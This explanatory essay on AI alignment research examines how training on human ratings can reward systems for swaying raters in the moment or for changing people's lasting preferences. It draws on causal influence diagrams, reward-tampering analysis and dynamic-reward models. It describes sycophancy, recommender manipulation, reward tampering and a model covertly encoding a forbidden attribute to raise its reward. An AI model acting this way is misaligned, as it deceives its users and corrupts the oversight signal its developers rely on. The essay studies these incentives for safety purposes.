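# Manipulating a Momentary Rating versus Changing a Person's Lasting Preferences

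## What a rating is used for, and two ways an output can change it

Developers use people's ratings of AI outputs to train many of the systems that produce them, including chatbots and the recommender systems that choose what a social media feed or video site shows next. A rating is any human judgment of an output that serves as a training signal, such as a score out of five, a thumbs-up, a click on a headline, or a choice between two answers. The rater is whoever supplies it, whether a user who taps a thumbs-down icon or a contractor paid to compare answers all day.

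Developers want the rating to track how good the output is. But an output can also influence the rater, either by swaying the judgment as the person makes it or by changing what the person wants from then on. Writers on AI safety have often called both effects "manipulation" without distinguishing them, but different kinds of training reward each one, and a change in training that removes the reward for one can leave the reward for the other in place.

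### From ratings to reward

Ratings affect a model most directly when developers train it on users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025, the company released a GPT-4o update whose training included a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote afterwards that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that it had probably amplified the flattery that led the company to withdraw the update within days.

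The longer route uses a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that get high numbers, using the reward model's scores in place of raters' judgments. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last stage.

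The usual way to fit such a model carries the name Bradley–Terry. It treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that a rater picks one over the other:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{rater picks } A)}{P(\text{rater picks } B)} = r(A) - r(B)$$

If raters choose A three times out of four, A's score ends up about 1.1 above B's. The equation has no term for their reasons. Developers usually discard the strength of a preference too. Lambert mentions an early Anthropic interface that offered raters eight grades, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the developers reduced each judgment to which answer won before fitting the reward model.

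### Horizon and myopic training

A few terms from reinforcement learning are unavoidable here, and Lambert explains most of them with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action: heater on below 70 degrees, off otherwise. The reward is the number that each step earns, in this case 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 when it is not. The horizon, written T, is how many steps of reward, counted from the current output, the training objective adds up. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards the further off they are. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

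$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the room at step t and $a_t$ is the action.

Whether an action with a delayed reward is worth taking can depend on the horizon alone. Suppose the room is at 65 degrees, which is out of range, and the heater warms it by one degree per step. No action can get an immediate reward, so an objective with a horizon of 1 gives no reason to heat the room. With the same reward function and a horizon of 10, a policy that turns the heater on brings the room to 68 degrees at t = 3 and holds it in range, which gets seven points, or about 3.8 if γ is 0.9. Leaving the heater off gets none.

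Myopic training is training with a horizon of 1. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for training on human feedback, described myopic agents as maximising only the present timestep's reward, and suggested that they might avoid some kinds of misbehaviour that bring reward only after several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *MONA* and point out that a discount factor of 0 is equivalent, since it removes every reward after the first from the sum.

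Ordinary chatbot training on human feedback is usually myopic already. Lambert explains that prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model's answer does not determine the next prompt, so each episode is one prompt and one answer. A "step" is an entire answer, however long. Developers can also model a conversation of several turns as a problem with a longer horizon. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning are routinely trained over longer horizons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes them as maximising engagement, such as clicks, summed over a series of recommendations.

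"Myopic" describes the objective, not necessarily the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models that learn only to predict the next token, roughly the next word or piece of a word, yet produce coherent paragraphs. Training creates an incentive for an effect when producing that effect raises the reward that the objective counts. A side effect is a change that an output causes even though the change earns no reward, such as the thermostat's electricity bill.

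### Momentary influence and lasting preference change

Someone asks a chatbot which of two visas to apply for. The answer is brisk and certain, and the person gives it five out of five. Rereading it the next morning, the person notices that it never offered a reason, and would now give it three. The tone raised the original score through momentary influence, which is an effect of an output on the rater's judgment at the time of rating that need not last. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), in a survey of what ratings reward besides the qualities that raters are supposed to judge, cites 2024 work by Hosking and colleagues in which people took assertive responses to be more factual than they were.

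Suppose a reader opens a news feed for local politics and long reports. The feed ranks items by clicks, and over the months it fills with crime clips and celebrity quarrels. A year later the reader looks for such items on other sites too, and finds the long reports dull. This is a lasting preference change, meaning a change in what a person wants that persists after the interaction and shows in later choices about other things. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a similar drift, in which a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment surfaces more and more short, fast, high-stimulation content. According to the same paper, systems can alter people's wants on purpose or as a by-product of optimising something else. It is not possible to tell from the reader's changed taste alone which happened.

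Four questions help to tell the effects apart.

1. Does the effect fade? The visa answer loses its extra points overnight. The reader's new taste is still there after a year.
2. Does it carry over to other items? A confident tone lifts the score of the answer that has it. The new taste governs choices among articles that the feed never showed.
3. Would a person who never saw the output share the judgment? Someone who got the visa advice in flat, plain words would hardly give it a five, and the original rater, on hearing this, would probably concede the point. A person who never used the feed would disagree with the reader as well, but there the reader is likely to stand firm, because that is now what the reader likes.
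4. Does it show in choices after the system is gone? Take away the chatbot, and the inflated score leaves no new want behind it. Take away the feed, and the reader still picks up the magazine with the crime story on the cover.

Like the third and fourth questions, Carroll and colleagues' mathematical definition of influence uses a comparison with how things would stand had the system done nothing. A policy influences a person if the person's cognitive state develops differently under it than under a policy that always does nothing. Cognitive state means everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an output, including preferences, beliefs and mood.

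That definition puts a passing mood and a settled taste into one variable, with some justification, because the two effects differ in degree. An effect can last a minute, a week or ten years, and it can spread to one similar item or to half of what a person reads. *Constructive Alignment* also treats preference change as a quantity, and proposes one cap on the shift per step and another on the total over a given period. Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct their preferences when asked for them. If so, even the preferences a person starts with are less fixed than the visa story suggests.

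The few measurements available show cases spread along this range. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot answers straight after a conversation and again when a related email turned up, on average 44 hours later. They collected both ratings for 71 conversations. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the visa story, but the evidence is thin because the sample was small and trust was the only one of five rated qualities with a statistically significant shift (p = 0.045), which would not survive a standard correction for testing five qualities.

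Another problem with reading the drop as influence wearing off is that participants often lowered a score because they had learned something in the meantime. One participant trusted ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, emailed it to colleagues with complete confidence, and then heard from a colleague that the policy was no longer in force. The chatbot had given that person a false belief that lasted beyond the first rating, until it was corrected, and that led them to act, but it hadn't changed what they wanted. This case falls between the visa answer and the news feed without clearly matching either.

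People also change their minds with no system pushing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six comparisons in each of three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Choosing between kidney patients is very different from scoring a chatbot, so the percentages may not transfer, but the lesson for the first question does. A rating that someone would withdraw the next day is evidence of influence only if such withdrawals are more common, or lean more in one direction, than they would without that influence. Keswani and colleagues add that some of the changes may be legitimate results of further reflection,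 while others come from fatigue or inattention, and that choices alone are not enough to distinguish them.

Routine rating datasets don't offer much help either, because the same person is seldom asked twice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that most data on how people judge AI come from a single moment, from systems that were changing, or from people who knew which system they were using. If a user scores a chatbot lower this month than last, the chatbot may have got worse or the user may have become harder to please, and one score per answer cannot show which happened.

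### Two versions of the recommender worry

The best-known early statement of the worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Later papers that cite the book describe the worry differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) attributes to it the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) cites it for the claim that recommender systems can do well by manipulating users into more predictable preferences instead of catering to their existing tastes. Tom Everitt, then at DeepMind, co-wrote both papers, and both use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what can affect what, so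 the discrepancy does not come from rival schools of thought.

The first version reads most naturally as momentary influence. A burst of outrage or delight can be over within the hour, but the like it produced is already in the log, so the feeling doesn't have to last or affect how the person responds to anything else. The second version only makes sense as lasting change. A recommender benefits from a more predictable taste only through later clicks on items it has yet to select, so the taste has to persist and carry over to those items.

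Russell's own version is the second. He argues in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. His later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the claim and says explicitly that the algorithms learn to do this "in pursuit of their long-term objective". Whether recommenders in use at the time did this is an empirical question, and Everitt and colleagues qualify the claim with "if true".

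A mood can last, and a year of daily outrage may well become a lasting preference, so the two versions could describe an earlier and a later stage of one process. But an objective that counts the current like is enough for the mood version, while the predictability version needs either an objective that also counts later clicks or some way for the change to come about as a side effect. Whether a system "manipulates" its users is therefore too broad a question to start with. A narrower question is which of the two effects the objective rewards, and that can often be answered from the objective alone.

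## Why a single rated output is enough to reward swaying the rater

A person reads a chatbot's answer before scoring it, so the answer has already affected them when they give the score. Swaying the rater can therefore increase the reward, even when training counts only the reward for the current output. A change that shows only in the person's later choices comes too late to affect that reward. Causal influence diagrams formalize this argument so that a reader can check it arrow by arrow.

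### How the diagrams work

Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to work out which things a machine learning system could benefit from influencing, given the objective its developers train it on.

The diagrams have three kinds of node. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, stand for what the system chooses, such as an output. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, stand for the rewards that the objective adds up. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, stand for everything else, random or not. An arrow means that the first node can directly affect the second, except that an arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it decides. Arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. A directed path is a route that follows the arrows forwards.

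*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test results both directly and through attendance, so the lecturer may have a reason to influence attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, and the lecturer would like less of it, but the decision does not affect illness. The lecturer has also just seen the reviews of a recent research paper, but the decision does not affect them and they do not affect test results.

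A system has an incentive to influence something when it can affect that thing and that thing affects the reward. An earlier definition left out the first condition. Carey and colleagues point out that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues call an incentive with both ingredients an instrumental control incentive. "Instrumental" means that influencing the variable is a way to get reward and need not be a goal in itself.

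The exact definition uses a thought experiment. Let the system make its best decision. Now change one variable, X, to the value it would have had under some other decision d, and let everything else follow from the decision the system really made. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the total utility that results. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, a swap of this kind changes the expected utility:

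$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

where o is what the system observes before it decides. In the lecture example, the swap gives a lecture that is not online but has the attendance it would have had if it were. If test results would differ from those of an ordinary offline lecture, then part of the decision's effect on the test runs through attendance. Statisticians call such a quantity a natural indirect effect.

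Computing it takes a full numerical model of the situation, which developers rarely have. Everitt and colleagues' main result is a criterion that needs only the diagram. A diagram with one decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node:

D → … → X → … → U

The proof that the path is necessary has two cases. If no path leads from D to X, X would have been the same under a different decision, so the swap changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, the swap changes X but not the utility.

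Conversely, any diagram that has the path "admits" the incentive, meaning that at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram produces it. In one such model, the decision is a choice between 0 and 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The best decision is 1, which earns a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility would drop to 0, so this model contains the incentive. A real system may have different numbers, so it may not contain the incentive even if its diagram has the path.

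### One rated output

We can apply the criterion to the visa answer from the previous section, which one person reads and scores once. The decision node is the output, and the utility node is the reward, which equals the score. Three chance nodes lie between them: the quality of the advice, the impression the answer makes on the rater, and the rater's judgment. The impression includes any effect the answer has on the rater's cognitive state during the reading, such as inspiring trust or lifting their mood. A fourth chance node represents what the rater wants a year later, which both the output and the impression may affect.

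Two paths lead to the reward:

output → quality → judgment → reward

output → impression → judgment → reward

The training objective counts two points gained by a confident tone as much as two points gained by better advice, although developers hope ratings will rise because the outputs improve. Both gains are complete once the rater gives the rating, so an objective with a horizon of 1, which counts only the immediate reward, rewards both.

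Arrows lead into the rater's later preference, but none leads from it to a reward that the objective counts, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on it.

A numerical example shows the difference between the nodes. Suppose the chatbot can give the same advice briskly or plainly, and the rater would give the brisk version 5 and the plain version 3, so the brisk answer is optimal. If we keep the brisk answer but replace the impression it makes with the one the plain answer would have made, the score falls to 3, so there is an incentive to influence the impression. If we instead replace the rater's taste a year from now with the taste the plain answer would have produced, the score is still 5. Replacing the quality also leaves the score at 5, because the advice is the same in both versions. The diagram includes a path through quality, but with only these two answers available,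 that path carries no incentive.

The impression only has to last until the rater gives a score, which may be a few seconds after reading the output. If the developers asked for the score the next morning instead, confidence that faded overnight would not raise it, and only what remained of the impression by then could affect the score.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar contrast for systems that act many times. Their training method has a horizon of 1 and adds to each reward an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the system a control incentive on the states and rewards of every step from the current one to the last, while their method limits this incentive to the current step. They say that an incentive to manipulate the overseer remains, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. They also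 say that the method cannot solve sycophancy, in which an assistant gives users the answers they want to hear, because an assistant can do this in a single response.

### A second rated output

Now let the same person come back, receive another answer and rate that one too, and let the objective add up both rewards. What the person has come to want since the first answer can affect the second judgment, and a new path opens:

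first output → later preference → second judgment → second reward

The criterion no longer rules out an incentive to change what the person wants. In the news feed example, a reader who has come to like crime clips will click on the next one, and an objective that sums clicks over months counts that click.

A second rating rewards the first output for changing the person's later preference only if the training objective credits that rating to the first output. People rate the same chatbot repeatedly, but its training counts each answer separately. In a diagram of such training, an arrow still runs from the later preference to the second judgment, but the second reward is a chance node for the first output because the objective doesn't credit that output with it. The path through the later preference therefore leads to no utility node.

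The criterion covers diagrams with one decision, but this diagram has two. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), handles multiple decisions by turning every decision except the one under study into a chance node and applying the same criterion. If the path is missing, the incentive is absent whatever the system does at its other decisions, but if the path is present, whether the incentive exists can depend on those decisions.

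Carey illustrates the dependence with a combination lock that opens on the digits 9 and 9. Entering 9 as the second digit helps a system only if its first digit was also 9. Similarly, a feed that draws readers towards crime clips benefits from their new taste only if it goes on to show crime clips. Whether that benefit makes up for clicks lost along the way depends on payoffs that the diagram doesn't include.

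### One decision can cover many clicks

A diagram with one decision can describe training with a horizon longer than 1, as an example in *Agent Incentives* by Everitt and colleagues shows. In the example, an algorithm recommends a series of posts to a user. Its designers want clicks, but they don't want the algorithm to use polarising posts that make the user click more predictably.

The diagram has one decision node, which represents the choice of posts to show. The algorithm has a model of the user's original opinions when it makes this choice. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions, so the path "posts → influenced opinions → clicks" meets the criterion. The original opinions are not on such a path because they came before the posts, and the algorithm can't change them even if doing so would be useful.

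The single square covers a period of time. Carey and colleagues, who use nearly the same diagram, describe the target as clicks "over some time window". Someone who clicks on the tenth post has already seen nine others, which may have influenced the click. *Agent Incentives* notes that a decision node can even represent the choice of an entire policy in a problem with many steps. So the number of squares doesn't show how long the horizon is. Changing the person can be rewarded if any counted reward arrives after the change and depends on it.

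"Influenced opinions" need not mean a lasting change in preferences. Both papers explain the incentive on the grounds that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. A passing emotion is enough if rewards are counted over a ten-minute session, and the same diagram fits a mood that lasts for the session and a political outlook that lasts for years. An influence has to last until a counted reward depends on it. A system has reason to cause changes that take months to increase its reward only if rewards are counted over months, and even then the changes need not outlast that period.

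Carey and colleagues argue that the incentive exists only if the posts influence opinions and the influenced opinions affect the objective. They think designers can do little about the influence itself, so they propose changing the objective.

Conversely, an objective can have a horizon of 1 on paper and still depend on what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this with a language model that processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. Using nationality would therefore raise the reward, although the task forbade it.

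In one version they trained the rewriting step with a horizon of 1, but scored each rewrite by the outcome of a loan decision made by a frozen model, one that had stopped learning. The model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Each rewrite's single reward was computed only after the loan decision, so the rewrite could affect its reward by influencing that decision. No human rater took part, but the same reasoning applies to ratings. Applying the criterion requires knowing what has happened by the time the reward is computed, as well as how many rewards the objective adds up.

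### Tampering with the source of the reward

Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering addresses the same problem by focusing on the reward. It distinguishes the task people want done from the process that assigns rewards for it, and analyzes when a system can gain by interfering with that process. It deals mostly with software and sensors.

The main division is between tampering with the reward function, which turns information into a number, and tampering with the information the function receives. Feedback tampering counts as tampering with the reward function, because people's feedback often trains or updates that function. The right-hand column of the table extends this division to human ratings.

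| Kind | What the system alters | Example in the paper | Possible counterpart with a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function tampering | The function itself | Exploiting a bug in a Super Mario game to run code that sets the score | Making the rater more lenient |
| Feedback tampering, a form of reward function tampering | The human feedback that trains or updates the function | Replacing the manufacturer's wireless update with one of the system's own design | Steering the comparisons that will train the next reward model |
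| Input tampering | The information that reaches the function | A self-driving car using a GPS fault to appear to have arrived | Making an unsupported answer look well sourced |
| Exploiting an existing flaw, which the paper does not count as tampering | Neither | Entering a state to which the function mistakenly gives a high reward | Writing long answers for a rater who has always overrated length |

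The paper's running example takes place on a small grid, where a simulated agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. In the version with a changeable reward function, the reward at step t is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with a faulty function that rewards rocks instead. If it visits the square where the user stands, both settings become correct. Each setting also has its own square, and stepping on it flips the setting between +1 and −1.

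An agent that maximises its observed reward sets the reward for both diamonds and rocks to +1 and collects everything. If it delivers one diamond and two rocks, it earns 3 per step. Under the intended settings, the same delivery would earn −1, and leaving the rocks outside would earn 1. The agent gains nothing from a correction by the user, who ends up with a goal area full of rocks.

In a second version, the agent can tamper with the reward function's inputs but not the function itself. The agent sees only four squares of the grid, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to its view, which the paper compares to taping a picture onto a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, without moving any real ones.

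In the diagram for a changeable reward function, the shortest tampering path has only two arrows. Write $A_1$ for the first action, $\Theta_2$ for the reward function at the next step and $R_2$ for the next reward. The path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The designers want the agent to earn the same reward through $S_2$, the state of the world at that step, by the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. This path is just as short as the other, so an objective that counts $R_2$ allows for both.

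A horizon of 1 is enough for this, although the subscript in $R_2$ may suggest that two steps of reward are needed. $R_2$ is the first reward that $A_1$ can affect. When a person reads an answer and then scores it, $R_2$ is the rating of that same answer.

An action can't change the reward function in force before it, $\Theta_1$, even if the agent would benefit from changing it. Everitt and colleagues make this point about agents that evaluate their plans with their current reward function. An answer, however, can raise its rating by influencing the rater if the person rates it after being influenced. This wouldn't work if the score depended on how the person would have judged the answer before reading it, but people usually can't rate an answer they haven't read.

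Flattery may make the rater more lenient or make the answer seem better than it is. The distinction matters less here because, either way, the influence comes after the output and before the rating. According to the paper, what counts as tampering with the reward function depends on which part of the world one treats as that function.

How the argument applies to chatbots depends on which of the two training routes their developers use. If a user's thumbs-up is itself the reward, the user reads the answer before rating it, so the short path exists. If a finished reward model supplies the score, the path through a person is missing, because no person reads the answer during that stage of training and the answer can't make the model more lenient. Everitt and colleagues confine their analysis to systems that act in the environment where the rewards are computed, a condition met most clearly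 when a system learns while in use. They expect many of the results to carry over to training on previously collected data, but leave the details for later work.

Momentary influence can still affect a reward model. The raters whose choices trained it read the answers before choosing between them. If a confident tone swayed them, their choices reflect that, and the reward model can learn to give confident answers high scores. The language model then earns reward for the features that swayed people, without a person being present. In the scheme above, this counts as exploiting an existing flaw, but the flaw came from momentary influence, and the outputs it rewards are likely to influence the next reader in the same way.

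Feedback tampering takes longer when there is a reward model. Developers may collect new comparisons of a chatbot's answers and use them to retrain the reward model. An answer could then influence a comparison and so change the reward model, which could score later answers more generously. Training with a horizon of 1 gives no credit for this because the higher reward comes later. When the rating itself is the reward, an answer that influences the rater to rate it higher raises its own reward immediately.

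### What a diagram cannot settle

An arrow in the diagram means that one variable can affect another, but the real effect may be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore write in the reward tampering paper that a diagram can establish the absence of such incentives "and never their presence". When a rater gives every answer five out of five, for example, the diagram still includes the path through their judgment, but there is nothing to gain by swaying them. The paper notes the same exception for a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state.

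A diagram also cannot show how strong one incentive is compared with another. With one rated output, there may be an incentive to give better advice and an incentive to sound surer, and the diagram does not show which is stronger. Which one training favours depends on how much each raises the score and on what the system can learn. *Agent Incentives* lists this limit and also notes that whoever draws the diagram must know the causal relationships. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another, and if that is wrong, an objective can look safer than it is.

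Even when all the facts about a system are known, the answer can depend on which part of it one calls the agent. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the total reward that each action will eventually bring, and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole system, which maximises reward, then the future state of the world lies on a path to its utility. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, then its utility is a number available at once, and its influence on the future state looks like a mere side effect, even though the machinery is the same. So before drawing a one-step diagram of a recommender that maximises a "score" for each item, one needs to check whether the score already includes a forecast of later clicks.

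None of this establishes what a system is trying to do. Carey also analyses formal definitions of intent, in which an effect is intended if it helps to explain why the system prefers one policy to another, and proves that they have the same graphical criterion as the control incentive. A missing path therefore rules out this kind of intent too, but only if the diagram matches the system's own beliefs, which the definitions refer to. In practice, a trained model may also pick up habits that its reward gave it no incentive to learn. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model may still act as if an incentive were there after it has been removed from reinforcement learning. A model may also fail to discover a way of swaying raters that would increase its reward, even when the diagram contains the path.

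Even without an incentive to change the rater's lasting preferences, a system can change them as a side effect. Carey defines a broader notion, the impact incentive, which exists when every optimal policy changes a variable relative to some baseline policy, whether or not the change increases reward. A diagram admits an impact incentive whenever both the variable and a reward lie downstream of the decision, even if no path connects the variable to the reward. The rater's later preference meets that condition in the diagram with one rated output. In Carey's example, a recommender shows persuasive videos because the user would click on them even with their original preferences, and the videos change those preferences as a by-product. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If the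 outputs that most impress people at the moment of rating are also the ones that change their tastes, training a system to impress them will also change their tastes.

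## When changing what a person wants pays off

A longer horizon lets training reward a change in what a person wants, but the change may still not raise ratings overall. Ratings often fall at first, because people give low ratings to things they didn't want, and later ratings have to make up for that. The result also depends on whether the person rates with the preferences they had before the change or after it. Causal influence diagrams don't show the size of these effects, so working out when the change raises ratings overall requires a quantitative model.

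### A decision process in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person to the model. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ P,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

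S is the set of states of the outside world, A the set of actions, and Θ the set of cognitive states the person can be in. P gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

Each of these functions can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. People do have views about what should happen when they are in another state. In the paper's opening example, a woman asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some.

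"Maximise the total reward" is a complete instruction only when there is one reward function, because with several, somebody has to decide which functions' scores to add up. Three of the possible choices matter here. In the formulas, T is the horizon and $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state when the system acts at step t, before that action has any effect.

| Objective | What training maximises | Who scores each step |
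|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The person as they are at that step |
| Final reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{\theta_T}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The person as they are at the end, looking back |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, separately at each t | The person as they are at that step, with no later steps counted |

Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't avoid choosing an objective by treating the person's cognitive state as one more feature of the world and going back to a single reward function. In their view, this either selects the real-time objective implicitly or leaves the choice as open as before.

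### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step turns him back.

| | Original Bob's score | Changed Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Original Bob objects to the theories even for a future in which he believes them, whereas changed Bob wants them even if he later stops believing them. No policy is best by both sets of scores.

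Take the real-time objective first. If the system shows Bob theories at every step, original Bob scores the first showing at −100, and changed Bob scores each later one at +100. Over T steps this comes to

$$-100 + 100(T-1) = 100T - 200$$

while doing nothing throughout earns 10T. With a horizon of 1, influence loses by −100 to 10. With a horizon of 2 it loses by 0 to 20. With a horizon of 3 it wins by 100 to 30, and every further step widens the gap by 90. If the steps go on for ever and a discount factor takes the place of the cut-off, influence wins once the factor exceeds 0.55.

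Under the final-reward objective, Bob scores the same acts afterwards, and influencing him now gets the higher score with a horizon of 1. The system shows him the theories once, he changes, and changed Bob looks back and gives what happened +100. If the system had done nothing, original Bob would have given it +10. The initial −100 that original Bob would have given disappears because Bob has already changed when he gives his score.

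Whether training rewards influence depends on when the person gives the rating as well as on the horizon. The timing is easy to miss because people tend to describe training only by its horizon. An objective that counts one rating gives no reason to convert Bob if he rates before the theories have had their effect, but a strong reason if he rates after.

Delaying the rating therefore helps against influence that fades, like that of the confident tone in the visa example. But if an output permanently changes someone's views, waiting only makes it more certain that they will rate the output according to their new views.

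The myopic objective gives the system no reason to convert original Bob, since that would earn −100 rather than +10, but it also has a gap. If a friend or another website has already converted him, showing him more theories earns +100 rather than −100, so the system keeps him as he is even without counting later rewards.

### When does a rating arrive?

Real training resembles one or another of these objectives depending on when people give their ratings. A reader clicks on a headline before seeing the article, so the click reflects the tastes the reader had before reading it. Carroll and colleagues therefore match recommender systems that use reinforcement learning with the real-time objective. They add that, as of 2024, most recommenders in use optimised only for immediate engagement.

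Chatbots are harder to classify, and the paper lists ordinary training on human feedback under both final and myopic reward. If each step is one token, the reward is final, because the rater compares answers only after reading all the tokens. If each step is a whole answer, the objective is myopic. In that case, Carroll and colleagues allow the rating to reflect the rater either as they were before the answer ($\theta_0$) or after it ($\theta_1$).

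The two accounts differ on why flattering answers score well. Under the first, a flattering answer can score well only if the rater already overrated flattery. Under the second, it can also score well by changing the rater as they read it. The second account seems closer to what happens, since raters score an answer after reading it, but a long-standing weakness for flattery would produce the same scores.

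Developers could also ask for one thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a conversation and use it as the final reward for all the steps in that conversation. A chatbot could then use the early turns to change what the user wants from the conversation, and the user would judge all of it, including those early turns, by their changed preferences.

### Does the total show that Bob is better off?

The real-time objective adds original Bob's scores to changed Bob's as if they used the same scale. If the numbers are right, converting Bob gives him more reward, but the conversion can be defended on that basis only if the scores can be added this way. Carroll and colleagues doubt that they can. They imagine original Bob scoring strategically to protect himself. With a horizon of 10, he could make conversion a losing strategy by scoring the first showing below −800. Changed Bob could then raise his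 own scores to make it a winning strategy again, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting his scores.

Another of their examples makes the problem of scale plainer. A person has two cognitive states, and in both of them prefers the system to do nothing:

| | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Influence | 0 | 20 |

With a horizon of 2, doing nothing twice earns 10, while influencing the person once and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The real-time objective therefore rewards an act that the person disapproves of both before and after being influenced. The influence makes the person score more generously but doesn't change which action they prefer. This may be the more worrying case for anyone who trains on ratings, because scores rise both when a rater becomes more lenient and when a chatbot improves.

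The payoffs determine whether an influence yields a higher score, but not whether it is bad. In a companion example with exactly the same payoffs as Bob's, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman on a sofa to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired, but scores nudges at +100 once energised. Many people would side with original Bob and with the energised woman, even though the two cases are mathematically identical.

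### Short horizons or long ones?

Researchers have given conflicting advice about how long a system's horizon should be. Carroll and colleagues count *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) among the works that recommend keeping systems myopic to avoid incentives to influence people. But they also cite *Agent Incentives* and the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives by Farquhar and colleagues for examples in which a one-step horizon already creates such an incentive. They report from a 2019 talk that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait, which is also a kind of influence.

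Some of the disagreement comes from what people count as a step. In *Agent Incentives*, a single decision covers a series of posts. YouTube's 2016 recommender optimised one number per recommendation, but that number was watch time for the whole session, which depends on every video that follows. Neither is myopic in the sense of counting only the immediate reaction.

Lengthening the horizon has several effects at once, and different kinds of influence respond to different effects. Recognizing this resolves the rest of the disagreement.

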